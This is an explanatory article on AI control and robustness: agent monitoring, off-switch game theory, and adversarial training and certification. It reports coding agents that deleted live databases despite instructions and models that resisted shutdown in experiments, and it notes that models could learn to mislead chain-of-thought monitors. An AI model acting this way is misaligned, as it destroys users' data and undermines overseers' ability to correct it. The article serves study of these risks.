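# AI control and robustness to failure: what research exists, how it compares with interpretability, and what a mature field would need

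## What do control and robustness to failure mean?

AI control is the branch of AI safety research that studies measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if its own aims are bad. Robustness is the degree to which a model, or the larger system around it, keeps behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change or when an attacker chooses them. Researchers in both areas expect that something will eventually go wrong, and plan for it. Two neighbouring fields have different goals. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, to explain or predict its behaviour.

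### Models, agents and monitors

A trained model is a program produced by training rather than written line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. A language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools, takes in text and produces more text. Its developers can test what it does with a given input, but they cannot read its parameters, as they could read ordinary source code, to find out what it will do with an untried input.

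An agent is a model connected to tools that act on its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 participants from 13 countries, defines an agent as an AI that plans, works through tasks with many uncertain steps and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". If a chatbot suggests a bad command, a person still has to run it, but an agent can run the command itself.

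A monitor reviews an agent's actions and can flag or block them. It may be a person, a program with fixed rules, or another model. Monitors are one kind of safeguard. A safeguard is any measure, inside a model or around it, intended to prevent or limit harm.

### One deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company that supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, reports that the resulting outage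 lasted 30 hours.

The most detailed account of how the deletion happened is *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, an interested party. Abdelwahab says that the agent found a token (a stored credential) on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Users who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface (API), which deleted the database immediately and offered no undo.

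An alignment researcher would ask why the model produced a delete command when nobody had told it to. In Abdelwahab's interpretation, the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions ruled out destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for one. An alignment remedy would change the model so that it follows such an instruction even when the instruction makes it harder to finish the task.

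Interpretability researchers would want to know what computation led to the command. The agent later offered an explanation, and Live Science quoted a line of it in a headline, but this "confession" is weak evidence. The same model generated it after the event, and it may not describe the process that produced the delete call. Researchers try to study that process more directly, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property. Here the property might be whether the model represented the database as live or as a test copy.

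For control, why the model issued the command matters less than what could have stopped it from reaching the database, which in this case was very little. A token limited to a test environment would have made the call fail. So would a rule that a person must approve deletions, or a monitor able to block them. Unlike the written prohibition, which relied entirely on the model's good behaviour, these safeguards don't depend on it. Fortune (2025) reported a similar, earlier case from July 2025, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent was under instructions not to change the live system, but evidently still had the access to do so.

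Robustness researchers would look at what was different about the conditions this time, since coding agents finish many tasks without deleting anything. The cause may have been a distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In other incidents it might be an adversarial input, chosen to make the model fail, though Abdelwahab's account involves no attacker.

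Robustness can also refer to the service rather than the model. PocketOS went down, so in that sense the system was not robust, but it came back. Tom's Hardware (2026) first reported that the API had also wiped all the backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that further copies were kept off site for disaster recovery. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware later confirmed, and extended the 48-hour delay to its API. The "significant data loss" in the OECD record seems to describe only the first days.

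*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, defines safety as not causing harm and robustness as remaining reliable under non-ideal conditions. It describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database however the user phrases the task is robust to changes in phrasing but unsafe. The survey also treats safety as a property of the whole system, since unsafe behaviour can emerge from tools, memory and long chains of steps even when the underlying model is well aligned.

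### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computers have a finer vocabulary for incidents like this one, and it is worth borrowing. The standard statement dates from 2004, when Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out three terms:

- A **failure** is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
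- An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be.

A fault can exist for a long time without causing an error. Many errors never reach a user, because the system overwrites the bad state, never uses it, or has a spare component that takes over.

At PocketOS, the over-broad token and the API route without an undo were dormant faults. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "vulnerability" for an internal fault that allows an external fault to do harm. The agent's call was the external fault. The error was the missing database, and the failure came when the service stopped working for customers. If PocketOS had switched to a live copy of the database in time, the fault and the error would still have occurred, but the service would not have failed.

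The chain repeats at every level, because the failure of a component is a fault in whatever contains that component. The people who train the model see the delete command as the failure and look for its cause in the training. Railway's engineers see the same command as an external fault, one of many that a platform has to withstand. Much of the argument about blame depends on where one stops tracing the chain. PocketOS's founder blamed both the AI companies and the cloud provider. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, had already conceded that this is partly a matter of standpoint. It treats "fault" as a concept that stops the recursion, and accepts that a repair shop and a developer may name different causes for the same event.

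In the same vocabulary, robustness has the narrow meaning of dependability with respect to external faults. Fail-safe usually describes a design in which a fault leads to a harmless state. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit correct service would have provided. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit. Railway's dashboard came close to being fail-safe for deletions, but its API did not until the company changed it.

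### Random, design and hostile causes

The right defence against a fault depends on its cause. Some faults are random, such as a part wearing out or a cosmic ray disturbing a memory chip. Engineers guard against these by running several identical units in parallel, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They can also count such faults and estimate how often the whole system will fail.

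Duplicates do not protect against a design fault, because every copy contains it and three identical computers will all give the same wrong answer. For these faults, Avižienis and colleagues recommend separate designs for the same function, along with testing and repair. The remaining danger is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

Attacks differ from other causes of failure because an attacker searches for conditions that will make a system fail, including combinations that would almost never occur by chance. The traditional protections are cryptography, firewalls and intrusion detection. Failure rates from ordinary use are weak evidence of how well these protections withstand attack, and Avižienis and colleagues reported in 2004 that the field had no widely accepted probabilistic basis for evaluating security against intentional faults.

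Trained models do not fit neatly into this scheme. A bad tendency in a model is a design fault in origin, because it entered during development, usually without anyone intending it. Every copy of the model has it, so a second copy used as a monitor may share the blind spot. Yet the tendency can look random in use, as stubborn bugs in large software often do, because it appears only under rare and intricate conditions that engineers struggle to reproduce. An attacker can also create those conditions deliberately. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists defences against this among its priorities. If such an instruction had set off the PocketOS deletion, the token, the API and the outage would have been the same. A narrower token would have helped just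 as much, but training the model on a wider range of ordinary tasks probably would not have helped.

The PocketOS agent's actions closely match an entry about human operators in the 2004 taxonomy. In that entry, an operator deliberately breaks a procedure without realising the damage that may follow. Avižienis and colleagues class this as deliberate but not malicious, which seems about right for the agent too, as far as anyone has shown.

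### Where the two fields come from

Fault tolerance is older than the electronic computer. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, advised having independent computers (then people) make the same computation, preferably by different methods, as Avižienis and colleagues recount. The builders of the first electronic machines had to work with unreliable parts, so they ran them in pairs and compared the results, or in threes and took a vote. Meanwhile, John von Neumann, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon developed the theory of making reliable logic out of unreliable components. Avižienis combined these strands in 1967 into the concept of a fault-tolerant system, and from the mid-1980s researchers began to include deliberate attacks in the same framework. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed a similar problem in machine learning: a neural network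 could mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice. They called such images adversarial examples. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed robustness to distribution shift as a research problem alongside harmful side effects and the gaming of reward signals. "AI control" became the name of a research programme in December 2023, with a paper by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in California.

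### What control research assumes

The word "control" had a wider sense before 2023 and is still used that way. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired, which applies equally to systems that nobody suspects of misbehaving. *Position* (2026) comes closer to the narrow sense. It argues that AI safety requires effective controllability and that alignment is necessary but insufficient, and it introduces a benchmark of 900 high-risk tasks to test whether people can constrain, interrupt, override or redirect an agent. The benchmark largely tests whether the agent complies with a control signal, but AI control as a research programme has to cover agents that do not comply.

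Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) states the programme's question as whether developers could still get useful work out of early, very powerful AI systems, while preventing sabotage, if those systems were misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures. Control research therefore assumes that the model itself may be working against its overseers. Most robustness work does not assume this, and the opponent it studies is usually a person outside the model who crafts an input to attack it.

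If tests resemble real use, a model that only makes mistakes should make them about as often in tests as in use. But a model with aims of its own may have reason to behave well while people are watching, so good test results are weaker evidence that it is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* already describes behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. When test results are less reliable, it is harder to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

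The assumption is a planning device, like a bank's rule that large payments need two signatures, which doesn't accuse any particular clerk. One can adopt it without believing that present models are hostile, and the PocketOS incident gives no reason to think they are. Planning for sabotage also doesn't automatically protect against accidents. An access token with narrow permissions stops both, but an hourly review of the agent's logs for concealed sabotage would have come too late to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

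## What research is there on controlling AI systems?

Control research develops ways to limit what an AI system can access, monitor what it does, and let people pause it, correct it, undo its actions or shut it down. Other research tests all of these measures against a model that the testers assume is hostile.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the borders more widely. It came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It uses "control" in the same wide sense as the 2026 edition, for any work on watching a finished system and correcting it, and its control area has three parts:

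- monitoring and intervention for individual AI systems;
- monitoring of the wider AI "ecosystem", for example by tracing where a model or an AI-made image came from;
- research on how societies can withstand disruption and misuse.

A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* moved most of the second part and all of the third into a separate area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The 2025 text has only one bullet point on AI control in Redwood Research's narrower sense, so the many experts who agreed that "control" is a priority were endorsing something much broader than Redwood's programme.

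### Limiting, watching, intervening and testing

Limits on access come from computer security, where the usual rule is least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the access its task requires. This is the first of ten principles for managing agents in the companion report to the 2026 Consensus. Engineers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains its mistakes, or build hardware that won't run a job without authentication. Much of this work happens at the companies that build and host agents. Examples include Railway's single-project tokens and a practical guide to agent security that Arb Research lists among Meta's safety publications. University researchers study whether such barriers can withstand attack. At a December 2025 workshop summarised in FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), Dawn Song of UC Berkeley argued for software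 with mathematical proofs of its security, since a defender has to fix every flaw and an attacker needs only one.

Some monitors read a model's inputs or outputs, and others read its internal activations or its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, nearly all frontier systems have some monitoring, though its rigour varies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published research on reading chains of thought. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI told the December workshop that current models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and struggle to leave information out even when told to. But the written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, and if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train a model, the model may learn to produce reasoning that misleads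 the monitor.

OpenAI also has a model review every internal code change. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions to these reviews were positive. This is evidence that developers find the reviews useful, but only weak evidence about whether they would catch sabotage. The reviewer and the code generator are parts of the same model, so the same flaw could plausibly cause both to fail.

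Researchers in a related area, scalable oversight, study how a weaker overseer could supervise a stronger system, for example by having two strong models argue opposite sides of a question. The 2026 Consensus warns that scalable oversight could also make things worse if developers use it to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Yoshua Bengio, of the Mila institute in Montreal, proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but has no goals. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would break a safety rule, and block the action if that probability was too high.

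Intervention includes off-switches, overrides that replace a harmful output with a safe one, plans for responding to incidents, and safeguards such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. Even a cooperative machine can be hard to switch off, because a system spread over many computers has no single off-switch, and a self-driving car on a motorway needs something else to take over the steering. The theory of why a machine might resist shutdown comes largely from universities, especially the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the same city.

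The name "AI control" is most closely associated with tests against a hostile model. Arb Research lists Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main groups. Anthropic has a control team, and DeepMind has a "loss of control" team that also runs alignment tests. Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK institute told the December workshop that defenders had improved faster than attackers in the institute's exercises, but 6% of attacks still succeeded when false alarms were limited to 1%. Developers can use results like these in safety cases, but the workshop summary describes current methods as "nowhere near nines of reliability" (figures such as 99.9%).

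### The off-switch game

An off-switch is useful only if the machine doesn't disable it. A machine with almost any goal might have a reason to do so, because, as Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which leaving the switch working would serve the machine's own goals better than disabling it.

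Their model has one human and one robot. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is unsure what the human values. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Only the human knows which it is. If the human errs with probability e, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one, the robot's options compare as follows.

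| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | no action | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect human | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 | 8 − 12e |

A perfect human doubles the value of the robot's decision, from 4 to 8, by preventing the bad outcome. Human error lowers that value by up to 8 through good actions wrongly stopped and up to 4 through bad actions wrongly allowed, so with an error rate of e, waiting for the human is worth 8 − 12e. This exceeds 4, the value of acting immediately, only when e is below one third. Waiting is worth 6.8 at an error rate of 10% but only 3.2 at 40%, where the robot does better by ignoring the human.

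Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This matches a known theorem in decision theory that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision. The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If the switch went off at random, waiting in the example would be worth between 0 and 4, and the robot would have no reason to prefer it.

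The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the weaker its incentive to wait for the human. If it is 99% sure, with the same payoffs, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.9. A human error rate of 2% is enough to make waiting the worse choice. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off-switch.

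The single error rate e is a simplification. In the original paper, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, the human in the example would wrongly stop 27% of good actions and wrongly allow 12% of bad ones. Waiting would still be worth more than acting, at about 5.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

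Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if designers make a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, it will be easy to correct but will do less useful work.

### Objections to the game, and replies

Most objections to the model are that it assumes the machine gets certain things right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programming error. (The game is based on CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns what a person values from what the person does.) If the programmers of the robot above had entered the −20 as +20, the robot would calculate that acting was worth 12 and would attribute any order to stop to human error.

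In Carey's example, the machine has a sign error in its reward function 10% of the time, and in half of those cases the error leads it to ignore a shutdown order and cause a loss of 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since the best outcome is worth only 2, the human loses on average whatever they do. Hard-coding the machine to shut down on command raises the expected value to 0.9, unless the machine can find a way to avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module, so that it still works if the machine's beliefs and values are wrong.

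Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley had already conceded part of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features. They suggest giving robots richer models and watching for early disobedience as a sign that a model is missing something. They still defend some disobedience in the long run, because a robot with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve that human better than one that follows every order. For now, they say, designers should err on the side of obedience. Carey answers that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error remains exposed to the rest. I think Carey has the stronger argument for control research, because control is meant to keep working when the machine's goals are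 wrong.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether an uncertain machine would defer to humans. The theorem about free information holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic machine could not be certain of doing it. Designers may also want a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine will sometimes turn down free information because it might be misleading. Neth credits a referee with the reply that designers could avoid building such machines. He accepts this but considers it a real drawback, since many people are cautious in this way and would want their machines to be.

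The machine may also mishear the human's answer. In Neth's example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. The booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant misheard her answer slightly more than 1% of the time, asking would be the worse option.

Private information causes a different problem. Russell, a co-author of the original game, also worked on *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in which human and machine each see only part of the situation. In their example, a user wants some files deleted. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. The payoffs are:

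| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best joint policy, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

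Obvious remedies, such as telling the human more or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. But if the human knows everything the machine knows, or the machine can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. *Human Control* (2023) gives related conditions for safe shutdown, including that the machine can carry out a shutdown, that the human never requests one needlessly, and that the machine knows what the human has observed. Asking the human must also carry no penalty. In the +10 and −20 example, if consulting even a perfect human carried a penalty of more than 4, the robot would do better to act at once.

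Other critics doubt that the shutdown problem is as serious as the theory suggests. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such arguments need substantial extra assumptions to show that a machine would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to catastrophe. For instance, the machine might also care about human welfare, which a catastrophe would damage.

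Thorstad also examines the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the instructions explained how to comply, so much of the behaviour may have come from unclear instructions. None of the tasks involved serious harm, though, so the experiments are weak evidence either way about how models would behave in dangerous situations.

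The game is best used as a guide to design. Neth notes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so the one-third threshold does not predict what a coding agent will do. The game does show how much depends on the quality of the human's decisions, and that quality is hard to maintain when one person has to judge thousands of cases.

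### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 9.9 of the ten harmful actions on average, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

This is the base-rate problem. When harmful actions are very rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the company would need just over 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every ten working days, and one who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9% of the time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states more generally that the speed, expertise, attention and reliability of human operators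 limit which systems people can control.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. A monitor that missed nothing would catch only one more harmful action every ten days, whereas at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, reviewers would see only about ten false alarms a day alongside the ten or so real ones. However, a monitor tuned to raise fewer alarms usually misses more harmful actions.

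A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 100 false alarms and 9.8 real ones, which a few people could handle. But two monitors built on the same model are unlikely to be independent. The 99% figure is also doubtful, because a hostile model could choose the harmful actions that the monitor is worst at recognising.

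Overloaded reviewers also remove the machine's incentive to wait for approval in the off-switch game. If the human approves everything, waiting in the worked example is worth 4, the same as acting at once.

Limiting agents' access gives reviewers fewer false alarms to check. Suppose the company restricts its agents so that only 1,000 of their million daily actions could do serious harm, and all ten harmful actions are among them. The same monitor, watching only those 1,000, would raise about ten false alarms a day and catch an average of 9.9 of the ten harmful actions. One person could check all 20 or so alarms in a morning, and about half would be real.

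## How are models made to withstand unusual and hostile inputs?

In the example of a million daily actions, the monitor's detection rate was fixed at 99%, but a trained model's accuracy holds only for inputs like those in its tests. In use, inputs can drift from the training data without anyone intending it, or an attacker can search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers have studied attacks mainly on images, because a "small change" to an image is easy to define exactly.

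### Training on the worst small change

CIFAR-10, the standard collection of images for this research, contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. A computer represents each photograph as 3,072 numbers, with three colour values between 0 and 255 for each pixel. If an attacker changes each number by up to 8, the picture usually looks the same to a person, but a network may label a frog as a truck. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, and 0% after an attack of this size. A common explanation is that thousands of tiny changes, all chosen to push the network's score in the same direction, have a large combined effect, while the effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

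The main defence, adversarial training, is to train the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a minimax problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum, which ordinary training lacks, is the attacker's search for the allowed change that increases the loss on an image the most. The outer minimum is the developer's choice of parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over all images.

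The training loop alternates between the two problems. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, it runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Start each image at a random point within the allowed range, so that no value is more than 8 from the original.
3. Work out, for every value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction. Cut back any value that has left the allowed range. Do this seven times.
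4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce its loss on the attacked images.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

For instance, a value that was 120 in the original may range from 112 to 128. If the attack's next step would raise it from 127 to 129, the program sets it to 128.

If training brought the worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed attack could succeed. But the training loop only approximates the worst case. To test how closely, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which supports their conjecture that no attack relying on gradients (the directions in which the loss rises) would do much better. The result doesn't rule out a rare change to an image that raises the loss much more but that such a search misses.

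Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under the strongest attack they tried, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. Network size mattered a great deal, and small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label. Networks trained against a one-step attack, which takes less computation, had no resistance to the seven-step attack.

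Longer training can also make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network whose accuracy on attacked test images jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, at the 100th pass through the data, and then fell as training continued. The network was overfitting to the attacks on its training images.

### Guarantees from random noise

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Their method instead gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness, and it works with any classifier. It adds random noise to every value in many copies of the input, then returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

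Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability pA, and the runner-up has probability pB. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and the formula shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). For noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64.

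The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with what is known. Moving the image by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The worst classifier for this move has a straight boundary perpendicular to its direction, and the probability that it returns the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, this probability is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64, beyond which the other label could win the vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

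Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 therefore allows a change of about 163 levels (out of 255) in a single value, or about 5 levels in each of 1,000 values. More noise can extend the radius, but it also blurs the image. Cohen and colleagues measured the cost on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes:

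| Certified radius | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified at that radius | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong. It also covers only small distances of this kind. Darkening a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by a tenth moves it by about 2.8, far outside a radius of 0.64, although a person would hardly notice. The leaderboard's attacks can also fall outside that radius, since changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels moves the image by 1.74.

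The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least about 0.87, which shrinks the radius from 0.64 to about 0.55. Testing more copies narrows the gap, but each requires another run of the network.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly under attack. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, defines the standard test as an ensemble of attacks and invites outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular defence. In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unattacked images. The table shows the best entry from each year in which an entry set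 a new record.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 entry is the network by Mądry and colleagues. The record has risen by almost 30 points since then, with more than half of the gain in the first year. Between 2020 and 2024 it rose about two points a year. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, but this doesn't prove that the methods can't be improved further, because researchers may have moved on to language models.

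Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a reason to expect slow progress. They trained the current record holder on 300 million synthetic images, and fitted curves to many smaller runs to predict how accuracy on attacked images would improve with more computing power. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. In a small study, people also scored only about 90%, because the attack had changed about a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A realistic target is therefore nearer 90% than 100%, and some of the remaining error comes from flaws in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues still worry that such a simple task remains unsolved, because this suggests that making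 far larger models robust may be impractical.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The record holder's 93.68% is below the 94.78% of the leaderboard's ordinary network, even though the robust network is larger and had vastly more training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found the robust models 7.6 points less accurate on clean images on average. More than half of these comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, but the exact matches alone give 7.9 points, so the estimate seems sound. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the average gap was 17.5 points, and the best entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

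The leaderboard also shows how unreliable initial claims of robustness can be. Four defences that appeared in 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on its standard test. Bunzel names a model that scored 75.28% as the most robust, but RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

### Inputs that drift

Distribution shift can happen without an attacker, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or fog settles on a road that the training images show only in sunshine. These changes are usually much larger than 8 levels per value, so training a network against small attacks doesn't guarantee that it will handle them.

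Researchers measure a model's sensitivity to shift by comparing its accuracy on data from the same source as the training data with its accuracy on data that differs. Some create the differing data artificially. *RobustBench*, for example, has a separate ranking for common corruptions such as noise, blur, simulated weather and heavy image compression. Others collect data from a new place or time, such as from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training set. Even a slight shift can reduce accuracy. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures, and models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set.

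Since no training set covers every condition, another approach is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes other cases to a person or a safe default. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model labels 10,000 images and gets 1,000 wrong. If it abstains on the 2,000 images where its confidence is lowest, and these include 700 of the errors, 300 errors remain among 8,000 answers. Coverage is then 80%, and selective risk has fallen from 10% to 3.75%.

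All of this depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which can stop being true under a shift. If a new camera raised the error rate to 30% and confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, abstaining on a fifth of the images would still leave 30% of the remaining answers wrong.

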